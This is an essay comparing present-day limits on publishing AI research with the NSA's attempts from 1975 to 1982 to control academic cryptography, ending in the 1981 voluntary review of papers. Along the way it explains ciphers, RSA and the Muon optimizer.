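# Restricting publication of AI research, compared with the review of cryptography papers in the 1980s

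## What it means to restrict the publication of an idea

Restricting the publication of research means stopping, delaying or altering an account of a finding before outsiders can read it. Governments do this in the name of national security, and companies do it to protect an advantage or, sometimes, because they judge a finding too dangerous to share. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is an unusually well-documented case in the United States. From 1977 the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to control what university researchers published in the field, and in 1981 it settled for a voluntary review of their papers. In late 2026 the agency asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the wider effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

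These disputes concern when a state or a company can keep a research idea from spreading, and what harm that does. Ideas are hard to guard because people who share one still have it, those who learn it cannot give it back, and another group may rediscover it independently. Secrecy therefore mostly delays an idea's spread. It also harms science and may harm security. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm the country's security.

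### Ciphers, and why a code-breaking agency reads journals

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. It consists of a procedure and a key, a secret number that determines how the procedure scrambles the message. Good designers assume that the enemy knows the procedure and rely only on the key being secret, so a cipher can still be safe when its design is public. The design of AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key, is entirely public.

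Cryptanalysis is the breaking of ciphers by people who do not have the key. Trying every possible key to a modern cipher would take far too long, so they look for a shortcut in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such shortcuts, which the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither affects systems now in use. But an attack of this sort is a piece of reasoning, so anyone who understands the description can try to apply it or improve on it.

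Two people who use a shared key must first exchange it in secret. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each person two linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. In RSA, a public-key system named after its inventors Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, the owner of the keys picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, a stranger computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The owner has a private exponent, 7, and recovers the message by raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who wants to work out the 7 has to split 33 into its two primes. This is easy for 33, but nobody has published a way to do it in a useful time on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long. The owner can also sign a document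 by transforming it with the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public one.

This scheme needs no laboratory, and a competent programmer could build a rough version in an afternoon from the published description. That was a problem for the NSA, which intercepts and deciphers the communications of foreign governments and also protects the secret communications of the United States. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes what officials feared from open papers. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA would struggle to break, or learn that the ciphers they already used were weak and replace them. A paper might also disclose something that helped an adversary attack American codes. A theoretical advance published in a journal could shorten the life of American coding equipment, which stayed in service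 for decades. In 1982 the NSA was working on equipment meant to last through 2030, and some of the machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

The two jobs can conflict, however. Wallerstein also noted that American business was coming to depend on electronic communications, that criminals or foreign agents could tamper with them, and that strong commercial encryption was one defence. On that view, too much secrecy about cryptography could itself damage national security. American banks and foreign ministries can both use a better cipher published in a journal, so a reviewer who blocks publication to keep it from the ministries also keeps it from the banks.

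### An idea, a model and a machine

The closest AI equivalent of a published cipher is a published training method. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train it, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text and measures the error. The program then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error (the gradient) and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into shifts, and AdamW was the standard choice for most large models.

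Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, released an alternative. For a block of weights W with gradient G, the core of it is three lines:

```
M ← μM + G
O ← orthogonalize(M)
W ← W − ηO
```

Here M accumulates recent gradients, and the factor μ (typically 0.95) gradually reduces the weight of older ones. Orthogonalizing M evens out the proposed change so that the model does not learn only along a few dominant directions. The number η sets the step size. To orthogonalize M, the computer applies one short formula five times, with three fixed constants.

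Muon did well on small models, but its advantage shrank on larger ones, where some weights kept growing until the number format stored them less precisely. Liu, Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI fixed this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). They shrank every weight a little at each step. They also multiplied each update by 0.2 times the square root of the longer side of its block of weights, because updates otherwise get weaker as blocks get larger. The whole recipe fits on a page, and in their scaling experiments it matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation.

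A method like this is an algorithmic insight, meaning an idea for getting more capability from the same computing power by changing how an AI model is built, trained or run. Such ideas spread easily between developers. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training a model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens, using a variant of Muon. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used programming toolkit for AI, lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as other models that used the optimizer.

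Model weights differ from ideas in that someone who has them can run the model without knowing how to train another. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, for example, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its 2.8 trillion weights, which come as 96 files totaling about 1.6 terabytes. The files show how the parts of the model fit together, but they do not contain the optimizer, the training text or the many failed attempts. The ideas behind the model also matter a good deal, since Moonshot AI credits design changes with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

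NVIDIA used 256 of its GB300 chips just to measure how fast K2 trains under different optimizers. With Muon, each chip performed 1,080 trillion operations a second, including 51 trillion for Muon's own arithmetic, so the better optimizer added about 5% to the computation.

A government can count chips and stop them at a border, and a company can keep a 1.6-terabyte file of model weights on guarded servers and watch for large transfers. Neither precaution does much to contain a training method such as Muon, which is a page of algebra that an engineer can remember and take to the next job, or that a rival may work out independently. But nobody can train a model with the algebra alone, without chips and data, so withholding a training method matters most against competitors who already own the hardware to use it.

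### Six instruments

Governments and companies that want to hold back an idea repeatedly use the same six methods. The legal details below are from US law.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials whose authority comes from the President | People with access to the government's secrets | Loss of access or employment; in some cases prosecution |
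| Secrecy order | The Commissioner of Patents, when a defence agency objects to disclosure | The patent applicant | Loss of the patent; fine or prison |
| Export licensing of technical data | The State Department or the Commerce Department | Anyone who releases controlled information to foreigners | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Grant condition | The funding agency | Researchers who take the money | No grant, or an end to it |
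| Voluntary review | The author, after hearing the reviewer | Nobody | Nothing in law |
| Trade secrecy | The company | Staff, contractors and anyone who takes the secret improperly | Dismissal, a lawsuit, in some cases prosecution |

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. A theorem that a professor proves without government involvement therefore normally can't be classified. Cryptology is an eligible subject, but basic research "not clearly related to the national security" may not be classified. Classification usually lasts ten years, which officials can extend to 25. A leak does not automatically end it, so a fact can remain classified after newspapers have printed it.

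Nuclear weapons are the exception. Data on how to make them are "born classified", in the National Research Council's phrase, even if a private person works them out without federal funding. Cryptography has no equivalent rule. Apart from the nuclear rule, the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed only patent secrecy and export regulation as ways federal law controls privately generated research.

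A patent secrecy order forbids an applicant to disclose an invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents passes worrying applications to the defence agencies for inspection, and must issue an order if the head of one of them considers disclosure detrimental to national security, even if the government has no stake in the invention. In peacetime an order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed year after year. The applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation for damage caused by the order. An applicant who discloses the invention anyway can forfeit both the patent and the compensation. Wallerstein describes one inventor who was warned of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The process begins only with a patent application, so a scientist who publishes a paper without ever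 filing one does not trigger it.

Export law reaches further, because it treats some information much as it treats goods. The arms rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data*, cover information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defence article, along with anything under a secrecy order. They exclude principles commonly taught in universities and information already in the public domain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs a separate set of rules for items with both civil and military uses, where the term for such information is "technology". The law also treats releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export, so a conversation in a Californian laboratory can require a licence.

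BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* exempts most published information. It also exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. Information that the rules do cover needs a licence only in some cases, depending on what it is and where it is going. A licence requirement that stopped a scientist from publishing would be a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licence rule that blocks speech before it happens. The American constitution permits prior restraints only within tight limits.

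Grant conditions avoid much of that difficulty, since the researcher agrees to them in exchange for money. Wallerstein reproduces a clause that the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of university research, attached to a cryptography award in 1980. The grantee had to report any results that might need classification, let the foundation see them before publication, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. The foundation had no power to classify anything, so the clause only delayed publication while an agency with that power reviewed the paper. Federal policy has long been to classify academic research that poses a threat and leave the rest unrestricted, but the Congressional Research Service report *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* lists restrictive contract clauses among the controls that spread after the attacks of September 2001.

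When a mathematician has no federal grant, files no patent and intends to publish, the government can only ask for voluntary prepublication review, unless the export rules apply, which is disputed. In prepublication review, an author submits a manuscript to an authority that may request changes, delay or suppression before it appears. When the review is voluntary, the author chooses whether to submit and whether to comply. Submitting has little effect on the author's position under export law, because BIS still treats the work as intended for publication once the author releases it in line with the review. How well such a system works depends on goodwill and on whether the reviewer can give a convincing reason without revealing a secret.

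A company can restrict publication without any official's involvement by keeping its research a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, through employment contracts, restricted access and the threat of a lawsuit. The owner has no claim against a rival who arrives at the same method independently. Companies can use the same means when their motive is caution and not profit. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses behind the NSA's warning, will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. When a company decides to keep its research results proprietary, BIS no longer exempts them as fundamental research, and they come under the export rules. Those rules would not apply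 to a training method that the company posted on a public website.

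## How the NSA tried to control university cryptography, 1975 to 1980

Between 1975 and 1980 the NSA, or people who worked for it, tried to control the work of cryptographers outside the government through arms-export rules, secrecy orders, research grants and persuasion. No law gave the agency control of this work, and its officials were sometimes wrong about which powers they had. Much of the record comes from *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980), which reproduces testimony and letters from the agencies involved.

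### Who may pay for research on codes

In June 1975 a researcher with a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant who also worked with the NSA told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Fred Weingarten, who ran the NSF programme, held up new grants in the field and asked the foundation's lawyers whether this was true. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law. The NSA's legal office knew of none either.

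The next year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University introduced the principles of public-key cryptography in a paper called "New Directions in Cryptography". According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine, the agency considered the technique classified but accepted that the two men had worked without access to secrets.

The agency had also missed a chance to obstruct RSA. It reviewed and approved an NSF grant application from Ronald Rivest, who later used the money to develop the system. The NSA's historian complained that the application's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". A basic weakness of reviewing grants instead of papers is that an applicant may not know what the research will find.

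On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency "control" over all cryptographic work. Weingarten told them what the lawyers had said, and they dropped the matter after remarking offhand that they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for review but would not accept secret verdicts, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

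Three weeks later Corry wrote to thank the foundation for its willingness to consider the "security implications" of applications. John Pasta, who headed the NSF division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this. In November he explained the arrangement to Corry as he understood it. The foundation would show proposals to the NSA for its information, treat any NSA comments as ordinary peer review, and give the applicant an unsigned copy of them on request. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in April 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants. The letters are consistent with that finding, but Corry was plainly asking for more than peer review.

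### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the society, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that it and its authors might face prosecution for publishing on cryptography. He cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's export rules for military equipment, which covered cipher devices. Meyer interpreted the rules as treating publication in a journal with foreign subscribers, or presentation at a conference with foreigners in the audience, as an export. Justice Department lawyers advised the White House the following year that using the rules this way was unconstitutional, but the engineers did not have that opinion to rely on.

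Meyer did not name Hellman but listed the issues that contained Hellman's articles. Hellman and two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work that October at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University. Hellman had already asked the NSA which areas he should avoid, and its staff had refused to tell him.

Hellman took the letter to John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, with a memo arguing that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Schwartz thought publication was legal because neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented anyone from publishing unclassified work on codes. The Arms Export Control Act might still apply, but he thought a prosecution under it might well fail on free-speech grounds. He said Stanford would defend Hellman, but if a court convicted him, "we can't pay your fine and we can't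 go to jail for you".

Schwartz advised against letting the students speak. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would do more damage to a new PhD than to a professor with tenure. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to go ahead anyway. After talking to their families, they let Hellman present for them, and on 10 October they stood on the stage while he spoke. The government took no action. RSA was also spreading. After *Scientific American* described it that August, its inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

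Meyer had given only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. People then disputed whether he had acted alone. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director on the day Meyer wrote the letter, later called it "entirely a personal initiative". The Senate intelligence committee had reached the same conclusion in April 1978, finding that no NSA official had prompted him, but its study was classified and outsiders could read only a four-page summary. Corry and Boak had made a similar claim of control to the NSF three months before the letter, so Meyer's opinion was not unusual within the agency. However, this does not show that anyone told him to write, and the House committee repeated the Senate's finding without disputing it.

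### Two secrecy orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, partly with NSF money. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order, which the Patent Office had issued at the NSA's request. They could now face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if they disclosed the device's principles. The Patent Office did not tell them why the device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

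Davida could hardly have complied. He first heard about the order by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened. The department's secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would involve his colleagues, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it. The university's chancellor asked the NSF for help. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story, *The New York Times* then covered it, and on 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice lifting the order.

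Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. A mid-level employee had been able to request it without any check by superiors, and the material had already appeared in the open literature. But he rejected the complaint that the agency had interfered with academic freedom. He argued that someone who seeks a patent wants to profit from the invention, and that if Davida had chosen an academic journal "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Inman was right about the law, but this makes the order look stranger, because Davida could have avoided it by publishing the idea in a journal that foreign governments could read.

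The other order, issued at about the same time, went to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Inman made this decision himself. An internal article, "NSA Comes Out of the Closet", describes the disagreement within the agency over it. The article was top secret until April 2021, when the NSA released it more than eleven years after the original request. Patti (2021), in *Clarification*, dates it to the spring 1996 issue of *Cryptologic Quarterly*, the agency's journal.

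A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the relevant passage. The agency's research and communications-security directorates opposed keeping the invention secret. Howard Rosenblum, a deputy director, called the scrambler "a sophisticated use of well-known, open-source techniques". It used spread spectrum, which spreads a radio signal over many frequencies. He thought so many unclassified systems already used this technique that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate considered the invention dangerous. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and asked for the order.

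Nicolai accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, less than six months after imposing it, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that a publicity agent had contacted him on the same day as the inventors' lawyer. He told Congress that the controversy had probably helped to sell the scrambler, since customers would assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict was worth buying.

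After these cases, the agency required a board of senior employees to agree before it requested an order on any patent application. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force. Six covered cryptographic inventions from the 1930s. William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist of his day, had made four of these, alone or with a colleague. Inman said this was "brilliant work" that still deserved protection.

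### Inman's case for restraint

When Inman started his job, he was puzzled that academics cared about cryptography. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the only customers for encryption he knew of, apart from governments, were drug dealers. He went to California to ask, and researchers at Stanford and elsewhere told him that commercial computers would soon need protection that the government would not provide. He accepted that the problem was real, but he still feared that foreign governments would adopt the researchers' ciphers.

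An internal panel gave Inman, the NSA's director, three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try persuasion. The panel thought the damage was already too serious to do nothing. In October 1978, in the first press interview given by an NSA director, Inman indicated that he would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act. The resulting bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history, because Congress wanted to lift military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected individual rights.

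He made the case publicly in January 1979, in a speech to an association of military communications specialists. He said the NSA sometimes broke foreign ciphers. If many talented academics worked on the same problems and published their answers, he argued, some would repeat those successes and prompt foreign governments to improve their ciphers. He added that academics might also hit on the principles behind American cipher machines.

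The second risk was worse because the NSA kept those machines in service for decades by modifying them a little at a time. Wallerstein explained that faster publication of the newest ideas would have made this practice unworkable.

Inman said that halting private work on codes would be "a disservice to everyone", and that any restriction inside the United States should cover only a small core of critical information. He also said the government should have to prove the need for a restriction, a court should review it, and anyone who lost money should receive prompt compensation. He was much more willing to tighten controls on exports of equipment and closely related technology.

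In March 1980 he told a House subcommittee that the government had already examined every idea to come out of the public work so far, usually years earlier. His staff worried about what the same researchers might find in another ten years. He said the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information because of publication, but he could not describe them.

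The House committee responded by citing the case of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers fought to publish in 1971. The NSA's director at the time had sent the court a decoded North Vietnamese message, under seal, as the most serious example of what publication would reveal. A *Washington Post* reporter then found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings. The incident helps to explain why the committee wanted more than Inman's assurances, though it does not prove him wrong.

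Part of the speech was also misleading. Inman said it was "totally false" that the NSA had intervened to weaken the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government had approved for its unclassified data and banks came to use widely. Corrigan-Gibbs reports from declassified documents that the agency had tried to persuade IBM, which had designed the cipher, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which gave an attacker 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have.

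Hellman challenged the argument itself, writing in 1980 that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment and that even they were catching up. He cited an estimate by David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, that the NSA could read just 4% of the messages it intercepted. By this reasoning, the United States, as the most computerized country, had the most to lose from weak civilian ciphers and little to gain by keeping them weak. The 4% was an outsider's estimate, though, and it did not measure how valuable the readable messages were.

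Opinion inside the agency also varied. The NSA's history of communications security, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security (2008), suggests that businesses and academics might offer the government enough to offset the losses from public cryptography. Decades later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the academics' ideas had caught on more slowly than he expected, and that less foreign traffic had been encrypted than the agency had projected. He said the harm to national security had been less dramatic than he had feared.

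### The Adleman and Rivest proposals

The argument over grants resumed in 1980, and this time it began with an idea from the NSF. In September 1978 its director, Richard Atkinson, had suggested that the NSA start a small unclassified programme of university research, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million, which would let the NSF reduce its own spending in the area. Inman found this "most attractive", but the correspondence lapsed that December.

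In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about two proposals, one from Leonard Adleman and one from Rivest. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that the likely results would seriously harm national security if published openly, and it suggested that both men approach it about funding. But Inman told *Science* that the agency was ready to begin sponsoring research and that these looked like good projects to start with.

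On 14 August, an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not pay for parts of his project. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". Inman phoned the next day to offer NSA money. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency might later try to classify his work and cut off his funds if he resisted. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". Rivest was also alarmed, because Adleman was studying what makes a computation easy or hard, a central question of computer science that applies far beyond cryptography.

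The foundation gave way on funding, and on 9 December 1980 it approved Adleman's proposal with the sixty-day review clause attached. It added the clause because President Carter's order on classified information, in force since December 1978, had removed the NSF's power to classify and required it to refer doubtful material to an agency that could. If the government classified anything, Adleman would also have to help secure all the related notes and papers.

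The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. MIT also thought the clause unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981. In April 1982 President Reagan replaced Carter's order with one that left the first judgment about sensitivity to the researcher. The NSA also got its own programme and made its first unclassified award in the 1982 fiscal year.

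### What the House committee concluded

The House committee published its conclusions on 22 December 1980. It found "no law, policy or regulation" to support the NSA's claims over cryptographic research, and no evidence that private ideas in the field were secret from birth, as ideas about nuclear weapons were. The intelligence agencies' efforts to restrict the work raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity". The committee warned that if Congress continued to stay out of the matter, regulations or agreements might give cryptography the same status as atomic secrets.

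The committee's criticism of secrecy orders went well beyond cryptography. The military's patent board and its predecessor had requested 41,432 of them in forty years, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. Most covered work that was already classified, but in the 1979 fiscal year 43 of the 243 new orders were for patent applications that had arrived with no security markings. Inventors had a right to compensation, which the committee called "more illusory than real". They had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had denied ten.

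The committee considered the secrecy order on Davida's patent application unjustified. It said the order could not be excused as a well-meant blunder by middle management, because the law made the head of the agency responsible. The Patent Office may also have been wrong to show the NSA the application. The committee argued that when a government agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for secrecy, and the NSF had paid for some of Davida's work. That argument was open to dispute, since neither Congress nor the courts had settled whether the limited rights a funder acquires count as a property interest.

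None of this was binding, and the secrecy system stayed in place. About 3,500 orders were in force when the committee reported. By the end of fiscal year 2020 there were 5,915, according to a Federation of American Scientists count cited by the same reader on Schneier on Security.

The committee commended the NSA for giving up old secrecy orders and welcomed the agency's new willingness to talk to academics. It also urged the NSF to renew Atkinson's offer, while refusing to let the NSA bring national security into the foundation's decisions about grants.

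The NSA also persuaded researchers not to publish, which was harder to trace than a secrecy order and may have kept more papers out of print. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the subcommittee about three articles withheld because of the NSA in about three years. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew a paper on breaking the M-209, an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from the agency. Scientists at Sandia Labs withdrew an offer of work on prime numbers for RSA after somebody put pressure on their superiors. The third was Deavours's own hundred-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He sent it to the NSA and asked for a reply in about two weeks. After three months an official phoned, said "it would hurt us" and asked him not to publish.

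His evidence on the first two papers was partly second-hand. He said he had been willing to hold back his own paper, "but I wanted a decent reason". The committee told the NSA to stop asking for silence without giving a reason, and warned that it risked losing the goodwill of authors who sent it their manuscripts. By then a study group of academics, with the NSA's general counsel as a member, was drafting a system that would depend on that goodwill.

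## The voluntary review of cryptography papers from 1981

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from the NSF. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) traces the idea to a request from Inman. Eight of the group's nine members came from academia. They were mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, and some university administrators. One of the eight was George Davida, whose invention the NSA had tried to keep secret two years earlier. The ninth member was Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel (not the Stanford lawyer of the same surname).

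Inman had said in a public speech that some people feared the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). The NSA gave the group two versions of a proposed law, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Both covered an undefined core of information whose release was "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". In Pierce's reading, either version would have made it a crime to publish a cryptography paper without a licence from the agency.

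Landau writes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the agency said it would prefer a voluntary agreement but might still go to Congress. The threat was weaker than it sounded, since Inman's earlier attempt at a bill had failed.

At first the members did not want to assume that national security restrictions were needed. They eventually accepted the need for some as a working hypothesis, and considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, with the NSA deciding what counted as cryptography. Wallerstein writes that they rejected this rule because they thought researchers would be more willing to cooperate with a voluntary system, and because they felt unable to judge whether secrecy was necessary. They had never sought the security clearances they needed to see the evidence.

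Compulsory review might not have kept much secret. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers facing such a law would "give 100 talks" about a paper before submitting it for publication. On 5 January 1981, two weeks after the House committee published its criticism of the NSA, the group approved a voluntary system for a two-year trial.

### One manuscript's route

Under the voluntary review, the NSA was to consult the technical societies, choose which subjects to cover, and then invite authors to submit their papers. It would have wanted to see a paper on a faster way to factor large numbers, for example, because RSA encryption is secure only if factoring is slow. The societies were lukewarm. The American Mathematical Society publicized the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit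 papers but did not ask whether they had.

A mathematician sends one copy of a paper to a journal and another to the NSA. The journal's referees check that the result is correct and new, while the agency's staff look for anything that might expose American codes or lead a foreign government to improve its own. The staff are supposed to reply promptly. If they want a change, a deletion or a delay, they must, "to the extent feasible", explain why.

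That qualification gave the NSA a lot of discretion. If the agency objected to a paper because some foreign ministry used a cipher with the weakness it described, the agency could not tell the author. It would then ask the author to cut three pages with very little explanation, which the House committee had just told the agency to stop doing.

An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a panel of five. The director of the NSA appointed two members and the President's science adviser appointed three, so the agency's choices were a minority, although the executive branch picked everyone. According to Landau, the members were to have top security clearance, so they could hear reasons that the author could not. She describes the panel's role a little differently, saying that the NSA would consult it before trying to delete material or prevent publication.

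The panel's opinion bound neither side. The mathematician could lose the appeal and still publish the paper unaltered, and the journal was free to print it. The panel could offer a second opinion from people who had seen the evidence and were mostly not appointed by the NSA. Cipher Deavours had no such second opinion when an official told him that his Enigma paper "would hurt us".

### The first 46 papers

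Schwartz left the NSA in October 1981 and gave an early account of the results on public television the following April, in The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). The system had been formally running for about six months, and authors had submitted some 35 papers. The NSA had not blocked any of them. A few had raised problems, and their authors had agreed to minor changes. When Wallerstein wrote later that year, the total was about 46. The NSA thought two of these had implications for national security, and both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Neither man mentioned an appeal to the panel.

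Pierce, by contrast, repeats a journalist's judgment that the researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. This is hard to reconcile with the 46 papers submitted from a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Even if some of the 46 arrived before the formal start, a good share of the field must have taken part. But the figure may be a poor measure of how many sceptics the study group won over, because MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA, and other authors had submitted work before there was a system, though not routinely.

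The programme's co-host, Jim Lehrer, asked Schwartz whether the lack of blocked papers proved that the NSA had been worrying about nothing. Schwartz said that six months was too short to tell, and that some of the papers in their original form would have put the country at a disadvantage. When Lehrer asked how serious the harm would have been, Schwartz replied that nobody could really judge, because in cryptology it is often impossible to trace who reads a paper and what they do with it.

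That answer was candid, but it meant that the trial could not show whether the review was worth having. Although an outsider could count the papers that the NSA had asked authors to change, no one could tell how many foreign ciphers stayed weak as a result.

### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member of the group to reject its proposal. He wrote a minority report, "The Case Against Restraints on Non-governmental Research in Cryptography". He opposed a formal system in which scientists would withhold results at the NSA's request, but he did not object to the agency reading academic papers, and he sent it his own. He told The MacNeil-Lehrer Report that the NSA could simply "get on our mailing list".

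He began by arguing that academic work was unlikely to do the NSA much damage. University researchers did not know which ciphers the NSA used, so they probably wouldn't expose one by accident. The agency would also be able to break the ciphers they designed, since "historically, every important code has been broken". The two problem papers are evidence against his claim, if the NSA judged them correctly. Schwartz saw the researchers' ignorance as a risk, because people who don't know what the agency does can't tell when they are about to harm it.

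The prediction about broken codes has proved partly right. By October 1982 *Time* had described how someone broke one public-key cipher, the "trapdoor knapsack", but RSA with large enough primes has held up. Even so, Inman later conceded that the harm was less than he had feared. Hellman pointed out that people who use strong ciphers often make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an agency read their messages.

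Davida also thought that control was impossible. He brought two circuit boards to the television studio. One was an encryption device built to the government's standard, and nobody could export it without a licence. The other was a general-purpose computer that would do the same job once programmed. Japan, Germany and Britain made the necessary chips, and people outside the United States were also doing research on encryption.

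Schwartz accepted that no system would be watertight and said the aim was "some incremental advantage". In 1981 this was a reasonable hope for papers, though not for equipment. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) counted dozens of scientific papers over five years, mostly by Americans. More than two dozen firms were already selling encryption equipment. Davida had a good argument that the ideas would get out, but it did not show that delaying them was worthless.

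Another premise was that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. For example, schoolchildren do factoring, and RSA depends on it. Landau asked whether the NSA proposed to suppress research on factoring. Stephen Bryen, a Defense Department official who appeared on the same programme as Davida, agreed that an academic might invent something well ahead of anything the Pentagon was using, possibly without knowing it. The NSA's reviewers avoided this problem because they chose to object to very little, but more nervous reviewers could have objected to far more under the same rules.

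Davida made a stronger argument when he said that the public's need for encryption outweighed the risk to the NSA. He considered encryption the only effective way to protect medical files, credit records and electronic mail. Pierce cites a magazine report that American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer. Landau recalled that information from unprotected telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture had helped the Soviet Union buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973.

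Walling and colleagues interviewed more than 60 experts and warned that discouraging cryptography research could cause the United States to lose its lead in computing and information services. Because their study was unclassified, they did not try to estimate the loss to intelligence from allowing the research, so they could not compare the two harms. Inman's later change of mind is better evidence. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decisions again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could supply ciphers to protect company and government information. He cited the theft of parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter as an example.

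Davida expected research to suffer if scientists held back even a small number of results. William Carey, who ran the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explained why by comparing science to billiards, with ideas bouncing from one scientist to another and changing with each collision. The trial never really tested this, because the NSA stopped no papers. Applications to the NSF for cryptology grants rose by 10%, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science. Landau thought it was too early to detect a chilling effect, and a count of applications would not show which questions people had decided to avoid.

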